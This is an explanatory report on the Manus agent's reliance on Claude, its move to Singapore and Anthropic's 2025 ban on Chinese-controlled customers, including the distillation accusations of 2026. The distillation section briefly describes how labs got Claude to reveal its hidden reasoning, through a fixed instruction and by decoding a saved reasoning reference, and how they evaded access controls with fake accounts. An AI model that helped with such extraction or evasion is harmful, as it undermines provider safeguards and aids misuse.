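# Manus's reliance on Claude and Anthropic's 2025 ban on Chinese-controlled customers

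## How Manus came to depend on Claude

Manus is an AI agent, a program that takes an instruction in ordinary language, such as to screen résumés or plan a trip, and carries out the steps by itself on a cloud computer. Butterfly Effect, a company founded in China, launched it in March 2025. Much of its reasoning came from Claude, a family of language models that the American company Anthropic sells to other firms for use in their products. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies under Chinese control, wherever they operate. Manus had by then moved to Singapore. Meta later bought it, the Chinese government ordered the purchase undone, and in 2026 a group of mostly Chinese investors bought it back. Each of these changes was relevant to whether Anthropic's rules allowed the company to buy Claude.

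### Butterfly Effect and the launch

Xiao Hong, the chief executive, had already built a business on other firms' models. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025), in 2022 he started Monica, a browser extension that gave customers outside China several language models in one place. (Early press reports often call the company itself Monica.) His co-founder and chief scientist, Yichao "Peak" Ji, recalled in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025) that he had trained language models from scratch at his last startup, and that GPT-3 made them "irrelevant overnight". That experience led him to build Manus on frontier models, the most capable on the market, rather than have the team train its own agent model on open-source foundations.

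Butterfly Effect also had a financial reason to use an existing model. In *China's Manus follows DeepSeek in challenging U.S. AI lead*, Rai, Zhu and Chan (2025) cited Chinese media reports that the company had raised a little over $10 million from venture funds that included ZhenFund and HongShan. They noted that training a cutting-edge system from scratch can cost tens of millions.

The preview opened on 6 March 2025 to people with an invitation code. Resellers were reportedly asking 50,000 to 100,000 yuan for one, though ChinaTalk's *Manus* doubted that anybody had paid that much. The company claimed better results than OpenAI's Deep Research on GAIA, a test of practical tasks for AI assistants, but published too little for outsiders to check this. Some early users said they had never seen anything like the product, while others complained that it was slow, crashed mid-task and got facts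 wrong. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, told Rai and colleagues that it was "a half-finished product".

### How an agent runs on a rented model

A language model only produces text, so to turn one into an agent, a company writes software that treats some of that text as commands. In the cycle Ji's post describes, the model reads the context, which holds its instructions, a list of the available tools, the user's request and a record of everything done so far. It then picks one action, such as opening a web page or running a command, and writes it as a short structured call. Manus's software carries out the call in a sandbox, a virtual computer set aside for the task, adds the result to the end of the context and sends it all back to the model. The cycle repeats until the task is finished. Ji wrote that an average task takes about 50 tool calls.

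A model can lose track of the user's request over a run that long. Manus therefore has it keep a to-do file and rewrite the file as it works, which repeats the goals at the end of the context, where the model attends to them best. Manus also stores bulky material in files. The software can drop a web page's text from the context as long as it keeps the address, because the agent can fetch the page again.

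Butterfly Effect paid for API access to the models that Manus used. The models ran on their providers' servers, and the providers could withdraw access. When Manus used Claude, each step of a task was a separate request to Anthropic. If Anthropic had closed the account halfway through a task, the agent would have stopped at its next step.

The loop also magnifies small differences between models. If a task takes 50 steps and every one has to succeed, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right finishes about 61 percent of tasks, and one that gets 98 percent right finishes about 36 percent. Real agents do better than this because they can notice an error and try again, an ability Ji considers one of the clearest signs of a true agent. Even so, a company in this business has a strong reason to want the best model it can get.

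### Which models Manus used

The first evidence came from an X user called Jian, who asked Manus for the code that ran in its sandbox a few days after the launch. Jian got the code and concluded that the agent was Claude Sonnet with 29 tools and Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a model operate a web browser. Ji replied on X on 10 March. The Decoder reported that he confirmed the basic architecture and named the models as Claude 3.5 Sonnet v1 and several versions of Qwen, the open models of the Chinese company Alibaba, which his team had fine-tuned (trained further for its own purposes). The team was also testing the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet and liked the results.

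Other accounts from that week claimed more than Ji did. TBPN Digest's *Manus AI* (2025) said the product ran entirely on Claude, omitting Qwen. AI Proem's *Manus AI Partners with Alibaba; China's LinkedIn, Kanzhun, Announces AI Products* relayed a report that the model was already Claude 3.7. Ji's statement is better evidence on both points. But he did not explain how Manus divided the work between Claude and Qwen, so Claude's share in March 2025 remains unknown.

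A GitHub user, jlia0, also posted a long text that purports to contain the agent's prompts and tool definitions. It describes a loop with one tool call per turn, which fits what Ji wrote four months later. However, a reader asked for the text's source, and Ji had already warned that prompts users extract from Manus are usually made up, because the agent that talks to the user has no access to the information held by the planning and knowledge agents.

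Later statements show Manus keeping up with Anthropic's releases. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, its announcement, *Claude 4*, listed Manus among the firms praising the model, for its handling of complex instructions, its reasoning and the look of its output. Ji gave the fullest account in October 2025, a month after the ownership rule, in *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*. He told developers that Manus was then using no open-source models, which would mean it had dropped Qwen. He called Anthropic's model "the best choice" for agent work, but said Manus had also begun to send some tasks to other models. He recommended Google's Gemini for images and other media and OpenAI's models for hard mathematics and reasoning.

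### What a task cost

Ji dropped open-source models because the way the agent's loop uses text made them expensive, even though anyone may run them without paying a licence fee. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, and set separate prices for what the model reads and what it writes. An agent rereads its whole history at every step and then writes a line or two. In Manus, the ratio of input to output averaged about 100 to 1.

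Take an illustrative task of 50 steps, each of which adds 2,000 tokens to the context. The model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last:

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens

At the Sonnet price of $3 per million input tokens, that comes to $7.65. But only 100,000 of those tokens are new. The model has already processed the other 2.45 million, and a provider can store and reuse the results, which is called caching. Ji gave the price of cached input for Claude Sonnet as $0.30 per million tokens. At that price, the repeated tokens cost about $0.74 and the new ones $0.30, or roughly $1.04 in all, before any charge for writing to the cache. With 100 input tokens for every output token, the model writes some 25,500 tokens, which add only $0.38 at Anthropic's price of $15 per million.

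The saving applies only to input before the first token that differs from the earlier request, so a timestamp precise to the second at the top of the prompt prevents reuse of everything after it. Ji's team kept the start of its prompts fixed and added only to the end. Ji called the share of input served from the cache the single most important number for an agent in production.

This helps explain why Ji found that, at Manus's scale, the big providers' flagship models could sometimes be cheaper than open-source ones. In the example, a rival model without caching would have to cost less than about 41 cents per million input tokens to be cheaper than Claude with caching. Open-source software can cache too, but Ji said that it made spreading a cache over many machines very hard, and that the big providers had already solved this problem worldwide. His comparison covers only Manus, and he gave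 no figures for the open-source alternative. Manus therefore relied on Anthropic's servers as well as its model.

### The "wrapper" dispute

Critics called Manus a wrapper, a dismissive industry term for a thin layer of software over somebody else's model. TBPN Digest accused the company of deliberately hiding how much it relied on existing models and tools. That accusation looks weak, because although the launch video mentioned only "several distinct models" without naming them, Ji named them within days. He also described the sandbox code as only lightly obfuscated and said that Manus would not exist without open source.

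It is debatable whether the layer Butterfly Effect built around the models was thin. The company owned the prompts, the tools, the interface, the methods for managing context and the relationship with users, and it paid for financial and other data services on their behalf. Manus has since described the sandbox as the most powerful of the "hands" it gives to AI models, though the company rented the sandbox's virtual machines from E2B, which supplies them for agents. The team had rebuilt the agent's framework four times by July 2025, which suggests that the layer took substantial work. Even TBPN Digest thought the advantage in the industry was moving towards teams that connect ordinary models well to browsers and databases.

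Ji himself supplied the critics' best evidence. In October, he said the biggest improvements since the launch had come from removing clever engineering and "trusting the model a little more". If so, a good part of what users valued came from new Anthropic releases, which any competitor could also buy. So the surrounding system was a real product, but its quality still depended on a model that Butterfly Effect did not control.

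The software work of changing models would have been fairly easy for the company. Ji had wanted the product "orthogonal to the underlying models", meaning that either could change without the other. He compared model progress to a rising tide and Manus to a boat on it. His team tested its designs by keeping the architecture fixed and replacing a weaker model with a stronger one, so a swap probably didn't take months. By the autumn he was presenting the freedom to choose a model for each task as an advantage of companies like his.

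Finding a model as good as Claude was harder. OpenAI was the obvious other supplier, but it also kept its products out of China, as Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* noted. Switching to GPT would still have left Manus dependent on an American company's permission. Qwen would have removed the need for permission, and on 11 March 2025 Butterfly Effect announced a partnership with Alibaba. According to TechNode's *Manus partners with Alibaba's Qwen to expand AI capabilities* (2025), the partnership aimed to bring all of Manus's functions to Chinese models and computing platforms. Seven months later, however, Ji was using no open-source model and ranked Claude first for agents. Manus could probably have run on Qwen, but Ji, its chief scientist, evidently did not think it would have run as well or as cheaply.

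### What Anthropic's terms allowed in early 2025

Anthropic controlled Claude's quality and price, and also whether Manus could use it. The May 2024 version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) allowed the company to put new prices into effect within 30 days of posting them and to end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason. Anthropic could also suspend a customer that broke its usage rules, and it accepted no liability for the resulting damage. Customers needed its approval to build a competing product with Claude, and Anthropic already offered its own agent feature, which let Claude operate a computer.

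Those terms also allowed customers and their users to use Claude only in the countries and regions that Anthropic supported, which did not include China. Anthropic (2024) put the same sentence into its terms for customers who used Claude through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock. The rule remained in the later version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas' *Provision record* dates to 17 June 2025, so it was in force both before and after the Manus launch.

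The wording restricted where people used the service but did not mention who owned the customer. It ruled out use by an engineer in Beijing who sent requests to Claude from the office, and by a Manus user in Shanghai whose task ran on Claude. At least read literally, it allowed a Chinese-owned subsidiary in a supported country to serve users in other supported countries. Anthropic later acknowledged this in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which announced the ownership rule and complained that companies from China and other restricted places went on using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated abroad. The Decoder called this a loophole in *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

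It is harder to determine whether Butterfly Effect kept to the terms. The company had a Beijing entity and Chinese investors, and it was selling worldwide, which Xiao had named as his aim before the launch. AI Proem wrote that the agent could only be tested outside China because Claude was unavailable inside it. Judging compliance would require knowing which legal entity held the account, where the computers that called Claude were, and where the users were. Ji's statements about the models do not establish any of these facts, nor do they establish a breach. Anthropic advertised Manus as a satisfied customer in May 2025, two months after the press had reported both the company's Chinese origin and its use of Claude.

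That was commercial goodwill, and it gave Butterfly Effect no lasting right to use Claude. A company with staff in Beijing could serve foreign users with Claude only as long as Anthropic based eligibility on location, and Anthropic could change its terms with 30 days' notice.

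## The move to Singapore and the reasons reported for it

When Manus launched, Butterfly Effect worked out of Beijing and Wuhan. By August 2025, its offices in China were empty and its headquarters were in Singapore. In between, it took money from an American venture capital firm, and the US Treasury asked whether new rules on American investment in Chinese AI covered the deal. Observers have attributed the move to those rules, access to chips and foreign customers, plans for a sale, and the need to keep using Claude.

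### From the Benchmark round to the layoffs

Bloomberg first reported the investment on 25 April 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup behind Manus reportedly raises $75M in funding* (2025), the Silicon Valley firm Benchmark led a $75 million round that valued Butterfly Effect at about $500 million. That was five times its value after an earlier round from the Chinese internet company Tencent and the venture firm HSG, also known as HongShan.

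Manus's leaders were soon considering a new headquarters outside China, two people with knowledge of the discussions told The Information for *Startup Behind Manus AI Agent Navigates U.S.-China Tensions After Benchmark Deal*. The founders and some investors had also discussed splitting the business into separate global and domestic companies, with Manus working only outside China.

On 9 May, Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* revealed the Treasury's inquiry. The three founders moved to Singapore that month, according to The Decoder's *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team*. On 18 June, one of them, product chief Zhang Tao, told a conference there that the company "right now is headquartered in Singapore". It also had offices in Tokyo and California.

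Staff in China got official notice only on Monday 7 July, according to Chinese press reports cited in Taibo's *Manus cleared Weibo, official website shows 'unavailable in your area'* (2025). The next evening the company told the news site The Paper that it had adjusted some teams to improve efficiency. According to zhangxinyue's *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore* (2025), the company had about 120 employees in China and had moved more than 40 core technical staff to Singapore. It offered the rest severance of "N+3" to "2N", where N is a month's pay for each year of service.

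Reports differ on how complete the exit was. City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore* (2025) took the 120 as the total before the transfers, which would mean nearly 80 layoffs. The Decoder wrote that the whole China team had closed and that many of the several dozen people who had worked there until the week before had since left. A source quoted by the Chinese outlet Huxiu denied any change of headquarters, but Zhang Tao had already announced it on stage. The Financial Times reported in August that the Chinese offices were empty, so any staff who stayed on in July had probably left by then. Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) says Beijing reportedly approved the move.

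The Qwen partnership ended in the same weeks. In March the company had promised Chinese users a version of Manus that would run on Alibaba's models. By 11 July it had cleared its accounts on the Chinese social networks Weibo and Xiaohongshu, and the post announcing the partnership was gone. A former employee told a Chinese news site that the project would not go ahead. The Manus website had described the Chinese version as under development, but visitors from China now saw a message that the product was unavailable in their region.

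### The Cayman and Singapore companies

According to Zhang (2026), a researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, a Cayman Islands holding company and a Singapore operating company had replaced Manus's Beijing-centred structure by mid-2025. In this kind of arrangement, investors own shares in the Cayman parent, which owns the company that runs the product.

The 2025 restructuring mostly moved Manus's management and engineers into a foreign company that already existed. The founders had set up Butterfly Effect Pte in Singapore in 2023, under a Cayman parent called Butterfly Effect Holding, according to corporate records examined for The Wire China's *Manus, Meta and a Deal That Goes to the Heart* (2026). Manus's privacy policy had named the Singapore company as the product's owner since the launch. But the people who built Manus worked in China, many of them for Beijing Butterfly Effect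 Technology, which Xiao founded in 2022.

In January 2026, The Wire China's records still listed Xiao as the legal representative and second-largest shareholder of Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, and the company's Chinese version of the Monica browser assistant was still running. These records contradict *The Manus Decision* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, which states that the original Chinese entity was dissolved.

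The group also owned a research company in Beijing, Red Butterfly Technology, through Hong Kong. Taibo's *Manus affiliated company Beijing Red Butterfly Technology increases capital by 100%* (2025) reported in mid-May that Red Butterfly's registered capital had just doubled to $20 million and that Xiao had become its legal representative. Registered capital is money the owners commit to a company and may not have paid in yet, but it would be odd for founders to raise it if they had already decided to close the Beijing operation, so they may have decided that later in May or in June.

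The move did not require any shareholder to sell. The Benchmark round changed the ownership only modestly, since $75 million buys 15 percent of a company valued at $500 million including the new money. Interconnected's *Benchmark Invests in Manus* guessed that Benchmark put in about $60 million for 10 to 12 percent, and that Tencent, HongShan and ZhenFund supplied the rest. The split of the remaining shares is not public. The founders stayed Chinese citizens, according to Singapore's company registry.

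HeyGen, an AI video company that moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles, went further and asked its Chinese investors to sell their stakes to American ones. Butterfly Effect seems not to have taken that step until Meta bought it and promised that no Chinese ownership would remain. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic's regional terms did not restrict customers based on their shareholders, so having Chinese investors did not prevent a company from using Claude.

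### The American investment rules

The outbound investment rules, in force since January 2025, ban some American investments in Chinese AI and require investors to notify the Treasury of others. Benchmark had not notified the Treasury, which asked the firm whether the rules covered its investment in Manus and, if not, why not.

According to Semafor, Benchmark's lawyers had advised that the rules did not apply because Manus was a "wrapper" that developed no AI models of its own, so the money would not advance Chinese AI. They also said the company was not technically based in China, because it had a Cayman parent, employees in four countries and all its data on Western-run cloud servers outside China.

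Dependence on Claude left Manus vulnerable to Anthropic's decisions, but it also helped Benchmark's lawyers argue that an American firm could invest. Their argument relied on describing Manus as a "wrapper", a label that had been used as an insult. The argument had weak points, since Manus fine-tuned some of its models and Ji had written of the agent's "emergent capabilities", which Semafor read as a hint that the company might be advancing AI. The claim about location was even weaker while most of the staff worked in China.

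Moving the founders and engineers made that claim much stronger for the future. The move could not change where the company had been when Benchmark invested, so it mainly helped with later funding rounds and with answering critics, some of whom were rival American investors who had attacked Benchmark in public. Xiao was also keeping his distance from the Chinese state. In May he denied rumours that the Wuhan city government would invest.

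The evidence for this motive is fairly good. Semafor later noted that the move came almost immediately after the Treasury's questions, and The Information's two sources knew about the leaders' discussions. But The Information read those discussions as a sign that the company did not want its Chinese roots to limit its American business, which is a broader concern than the investment rules. The South China Morning Post reported that investors had asked for the relocation to avoid regulatory risk, according to GMT Eight's *Manus Exits China Market Amid $500 Million Valuation* (2025). Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing who advises China's commerce ministry, wrote in January 2026 that US investment rules had "undoubtedly" driven the company's withdrawal from China. He was judging from outside the company, but he had no obvious reason to make American policy look good, and he admitted that he had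 not expected the rules to have that effect.

GMT Eight objected that the founders had registered the Singapore company in August 2023, long before the Treasury inquiry, which suggested that they had always planned to go global. This is reasonable evidence of the company's ambitions, but it does not explain why the staff moved in 2025. The investment rules could also have been a motive for the early registration, since President Biden signed the executive order behind them that same month, though there is no evidence that the founders had the order in mind.

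TechNode's *Manus trims China team, relocates core staff to Singapore headquarters* (2025) reported that the Treasury was still reviewing the investment in July. Congress has since passed the COINS Act, which makes relocation a less certain remedy. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, says the act replaces fixed equity and voting thresholds with a broader test of Chinese "direction or control". The older rules remain in force for now, according to Freshfields' *New outbound investment legislation and FAQs* (2026).

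### Chips, customers and a future sale

A source close to the company told zhangxinyue that Manus had moved abroad partly because it could not get Nvidia's most advanced chips, which had slowed its work. Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao reported that the company's head of research had cited US export restrictions as a critical factor. These sources sound closer to the company than most of those who mention Claude. But Malay Mail reported that Manus denied chips had anything to do with the move, saying that it develops no large language models and so does not need advanced Nvidia chips.

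The denial is mostly convincing. Claude ran on its provider's servers, and Butterfly Effect could rent other computing power abroad, where its data was already stored. Fine-tuning Qwen took some chips, but far fewer than training a large model from scratch. But the denial also suited the company, because Benchmark's lawyers were relying on the same fact in their answer to the Treasury.

Xiao gave a commercial reason for looking abroad. In a 2025 podcast quoted by The Wire China, he estimated that overseas users might be five times as willing to pay for software as Chinese users, and pointed out that they could pay in dollars. The company's results supported his view, with subscription revenue reported to be running at $100 million a year by December. But he had already sold Monica to foreign customers while based in China, so the wish for foreign customers explains the choice of market better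 than the change of headquarters. It is still relevant to the move because the product's main market was the United States, where, The Decoder noted, links to China were increasingly seen as a risk.

There is weaker evidence that the founders moved in order to sell the company. Zhang writes that they wanted a "multi-billion-dollar exit", but her article appeared about two weeks after Meta announced its purchase and cites no statement from 2025. ChinaTalk reported that Xiao turned down $30 million from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in early 2024, but he may have treated a much larger offer differently. A venture firm like Benchmark expects to sell its shares eventually, and a company outside China would be easier for an American buyer to acquire. The prospect of a sale may well have been one of the attractions of Singapore, even if nobody had a buyer in mind.

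### Did Manus move to keep Claude?

Chris McGuire, who helped design US chip and investment restrictions in the Biden administration, made the case most strongly. "If Manus had remained a Chinese company, its core product would have disappeared," he told The Wire China, which was discussing the ownership rule Anthropic announced in September 2025. The founders had already moved in May, and the layoffs had come in July. The rule therefore cannot have caused the move unless the company knew of it in advance, and there is no sign that it did. It could only have given Butterfly Effect a reason to stay out of China.

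Anthropic's regional terms, which already barred the use of Claude in China, are a more plausible cause. ChinaTalk raised the problem in March, writing that reliance on Claude would make operating in China "illegal", though the terms were a contract with Anthropic and not a law. They still made Beijing an awkward place to build the product, because it is hard to improve an agent without running it, and moving the engineers to Singapore removed that problem.

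Several people made this argument in 2025, but none of them is known to have had inside knowledge. The unnamed investors zhangxinyue cites believed that Manus had to relocate to keep working with ChatGPT and Claude, but zhangxinyue does not say whether they held shares in the company. Shen Meng, an analyst at Xiang Song Capital, argued that agent companies are more exposed to such restrictions than model developers because they depend on access to other firms' systems. His reasoning is sound, but it concerns the whole industry and is not evidence of what the founders were thinking.

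The Internet Governance Project later said the company itself had wanted to avoid foreign blockades and use American models such as Claude, but it quoted nobody. Xiao came closest to giving a founder's explanation in a post of 10 July, where he complained of "many troubles that do not come from the business itself" without saying what they were. Nobody reported that Anthropic had threatened to cut Manus off, and Anthropic was advertising Manus as a customer in May, the month the founders left. If Claude was a reason for the move, the founders were probably guarding against a future loss of access.

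The end of the Qwen project also counts against the idea that Claude was the only reason for the move. Anthropic's regional terms explain why a Chinese version of Manus needed another model, but Manus had found one. It could have run that version on Qwen through a separate domestic company, as the founders had discussed, without using Claude. Taibo asked at the time why Manus could not work with Alibaba if restrictions from certain companies were the obstacle. Manus may have had too few people left to maintain a second product, or it may have wanted no business in China that could worry American investors, regulators and customers.

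## Anthropic's ownership rule and the debate over it

When Anthropic announced the ownership rule on 4 September 2025, Manus's founders had been in Singapore for about four months. The rule added limits on who could control a customer to Anthropic's existing limits on where customers could use Claude.

### What the rule covers

The rule excludes companies whose "ownership structures subject them to control from" places where Anthropic does not offer its products, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic wrote that this "includes" entities "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". A majority stake is therefore enough for a ban, but under this wording Anthropic could also refuse a company with a smaller Chinese stake if that stake carried control, for instance through shares with extra votes. Press reports often left this out. Semafor's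 *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), for example, described a ban on companies with majority Chinese ownership.

Anthropic's commercial terms give it further room for judgment. In November 2026, they set no ownership percentage but required customers to follow a separate Supported Regions Policy. They also said that lists introduced by "including" are not exhaustive. Anthropic may suspend a customer that it "reasonably believes" is breaking the policy. A customer in Singapore who disagreed would have to take the dispute to an arbitrator in San Francisco.

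Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a software firm in Singapore. The rule bars the firm, and would still bar it if it moved its staff or put a Cayman holding company between itself and its owner, because indirect ownership counts. Longer chains of ownership are less clear. If the Chinese company owns 60 percent of a parent that owns 60 percent of the firm, its share of the firm is only 36 percent. But it controls the parent, which controls the firm, so the rule's general wording about control would probably still apply.

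If two unrelated Chinese companies own 30 and 25 percent of the firm, they hold 55 percent together. The plural "companies" in Anthropic's announcement suggests that it would add the stakes, but the announcement does not explain how to count them. If Anthropic counted them separately, it would have to decide whether two minority shareholders, who might vote against each other, amounted to Chinese control.

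US sanctions rules are explicit on this point. The Treasury treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties together own 50 percent or more of it, so it would add the 30 and 25 percent stakes together. The Commerce Department adopted the same method for its export blacklist, the Entity List, in late September 2025. That November, it suspended the change until 9 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China. The Treasury's rule remains in force. Both rules count only the holdings of parties the government has already listed, whereas Anthropic's counts those of any company headquartered in an unsupported region. Both also apply at exactly 50 percent, so they would cover an evenly split joint venture, which Anthropic's "more than 50%" threshold does not.

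The rule is least clear for a firm whose founders are Chinese citizens and in which Chinese companies own only 20 percent. The founders' shares do not count towards the majority in Anthropic's example, which depends on where corporate owners are headquartered, and the announcement does not mention citizenship. If the founders live in Shenzhen and hold most of the votes, there is a strong case that control comes from China. If they live in Singapore, Anthropic would have to argue that Beijing could still control the firm through them, perhaps by pressuring relatives or seizing property in China. It could also point to any veto or board seats that came with the 20 percent. The announcement does not make clear whether either argument would be enough.

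### Anthropic's reasons and what the rule cost

Anthropic's central argument was that companies under the control of states such as China face laws that can force them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It said these companies would find it hard to refuse, wherever they operated and whatever their staff wanted. Anthropic feared that they would use Claude to build products that ended up serving the military and intelligence services. It also said they could train their own models on Claude's outputs, a technique called distillation, and compete with companies from the United States and its allies.

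An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. The Decoder reported that the executive also accepted losing some business to competitors, and that the ban covered customers who used Claude through cloud services. Anthropic had just raised $13 billion and could afford the loss, but it was still a large sum to give up voluntarily.

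### Which products lost Claude

Two months later, on 4 November, users of the international version of Trae, a coding tool made by ByteDance, shared emails announcing that it would no longer offer Claude. A Tencent coding tool had also removed Claude, according to GMT8 Press' *Byte and Tencent's AI programming tools have both removed the Claude model* (2025), which described Anthropic's new terms only as a possible cause. Trae's email cited only "service adjustments". But KrASIA's *ByteDance app drops Anthropic's Claude models* (2025) linked Trae's removal of Claude directly to the rule, which is very likely right, because Trae kept its OpenAI and Google models. Trae's location does not explain the removal, since it was based in Singapore, as Chang and Hsiao noted in *Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled entities from accessing Claude models*.

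Trae stayed in use after losing Claude. ByteDance counted more than 6 million registered Trae users and 1.6 million monthly active users at the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *Beijing flagged Claude Code as a back door*. These figures do not show how many people left because Trae lost Claude, and Trae had a separate version for China that ran on Chinese models.

OpenAI and Google restricted access by location. OpenAI's list of supported places for its API and Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* both include Singapore but not China or Hong Kong. OpenAI warns that it may block accounts that use or offer its services anywhere else, but its list sets no ownership test. Google's list for its Gemini API also omits China. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore with customers in Japan would meet location rules like these. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked for international firms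 in China, told AFP that Anthropic's ownership rule was the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company.

Companies that build on these models may have to apply the same limits to their own users. In July 2025, before the ownership rule, Cursor, an American coding tool that offers models from several providers, began blocking Claude, GPT and Gemini for users in China. The block depended on the user's location, not on who owned the user's employer, so it would cover a German engineer working in Shanghai but not a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore.

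### The evidence on distillation

In distillation, a lab sends many prompts to a stronger model, saves the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's contract already forbade all customers to train competing models on Claude without permission. The ownership rule went further by refusing Chinese-controlled companies regardless of how they planned to use Claude.

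Anthropic has since accused seven Chinese labs of distilling Claude through fake accounts. It made the first accusations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and much larger ones in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The table gives the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to each lab.

| Lab | February 2026 report | September 2026 report |
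|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | not named | no count |

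Much of this traffic was aimed at extracting Claude's reasoning, the text it produces before an answer, which is more useful for training than the answer alone. Anthropic hides the full reasoning from users. Alibaba got Claude to write its reasoning in the visible reply by adding a fixed instruction to each request. Moonshot saved the coded reference that Claude returns in place of its reasoning, then got Claude to turn it back into text in a new session.

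Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, showed Claude's replies to people who thought they were using its Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. One of these users, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person. This comes close to what Anthropic had feared in 2025, that the Chinese military would gain access to Claude through a Chinese company's product, although neither Anthropic nor the user had agreed to this.

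Anthropic traced the campaigns through internet addresses, account data and shared infrastructure, sometimes with confirmation from other companies. Its account has some support. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways round OpenAI's restrictions, according to Just Security, and on 8 September the National Security Agency and other US agencies accused six Chinese firms of similar conduct. Alibaba declined to comment on an earlier version of the charge. China's Commerce Ministry called the American allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), but it mainly defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. That defence does not address the alleged use of fake accounts and stolen payment cards.

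It is much less clear how far distillation explains the quality of Chinese models. Just Security argued that China's apparent efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. Anthropic found in its research that distillation can bring large improvements with fewer exchanges than these labs collected, but the number of exchanges does not measure how much Qwen or Kimi improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* noted that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI industry.

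### Arguments for and against the rule

Cook expected the rule to have a modest immediate commercial effect, since American providers already faced barriers in China and the affected companies had been choosing local models. The Decoder thought the rule might not matter much until American models were well ahead. Yet Chinese demand for Claude remained strong. The writer Afra Wang met a few dozen AI developers in and around Shanghai and Hangzhou in January 2026 and found none who used a Chinese coding tool, though she warned of confirmation bias. Claude was the model they mentioned most, according to ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026). Moonshot's decision to serve Claude under its own brand also suggests strong demand. Chinese companies had alternatives, but many of their engineers preferred Claude, so losing it hurt any company that could not get it another way.

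Critics also argue that bans push Chinese companies to build replacements sooner. In July 2026, Alibaba told staff to stop using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and promoted its own tool, Qoder. A widely read post on the Chinese forum Zhihu predicted that every major Chinese technology company would issue a similar ban within days, and that domestic tools would improve once programmers had to use them. Cai Peng, a Beijing lawyer quoted by The Next Web, also expected more firms to drop foreign AI tools.

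Jeff Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, observed that the wave of bans had not come. Even the Chinese government, in a warning about Claude Code, had given users the option of updating the tool instead of removing it. A market report put Qoder's share of Chinese AI coding at 47.6 percent, but Ding suspected that this reflected official company adoption, while employees kept using Claude. The substitution argument is plausible over several years, but up to mid-2026 the evidence mostly showed companies promising to switch and engineers being slow to do it.

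Ownership is also a crude guide to how a company will behave. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned his researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Anthropic had not accused ByteDance of distillation, yet ByteDance's Trae lost access to Claude. MiniMax, which Anthropic did accuse, ran a reselling service through a shell company with no visible connection to it, so an ownership test based on public records would have missed the shell company.

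Anthropic's argument about compulsion partly answers this, because the state could give orders even to a well-behaved company. Anthropic also found that it often could not judge a user's intentions from the requests alone. Its September report described researchers whose work on toxins could have led to either medicines or weapons, and concluded that Anthropic needed to know about the account and the institution behind it. Ownership is one such fact, and it is fairly easy to check when a customer is honest. But the state's power over a company also depends on where its managers, staff and data are. A company with mostly Chinese shareholders may have little else in China, while one with hardly any may have all its engineers in Beijing. The rule's broad wording about control lets Anthropic consider these differences, but it also makes Anthropic's decisions hard to predict.

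The most practical problem is evasion. Resellers spread traffic over thousands of fake accounts and replace each one that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 at once. Large companies use quieter methods. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* cites a Financial Times report that ByteDance and the payments company Ant used cloud services, Singapore subsidiaries or VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The Zhihu post described employers who let programmers buy their own subscriptions and sometimes reimbursed them.

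Anthropic responded with identity checks and better detection, and *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) described a further tightening that July. One measure, hidden code in Claude Code that could flag users in China or with links to Chinese labs, backfired. After people discovered the code, an Anthropic engineer said it was an experiment to counter account abuse and distillation, and that the company was removing it. The discovery prompted Alibaba's ban and gave Chinese officials grounds to warn of a back door.

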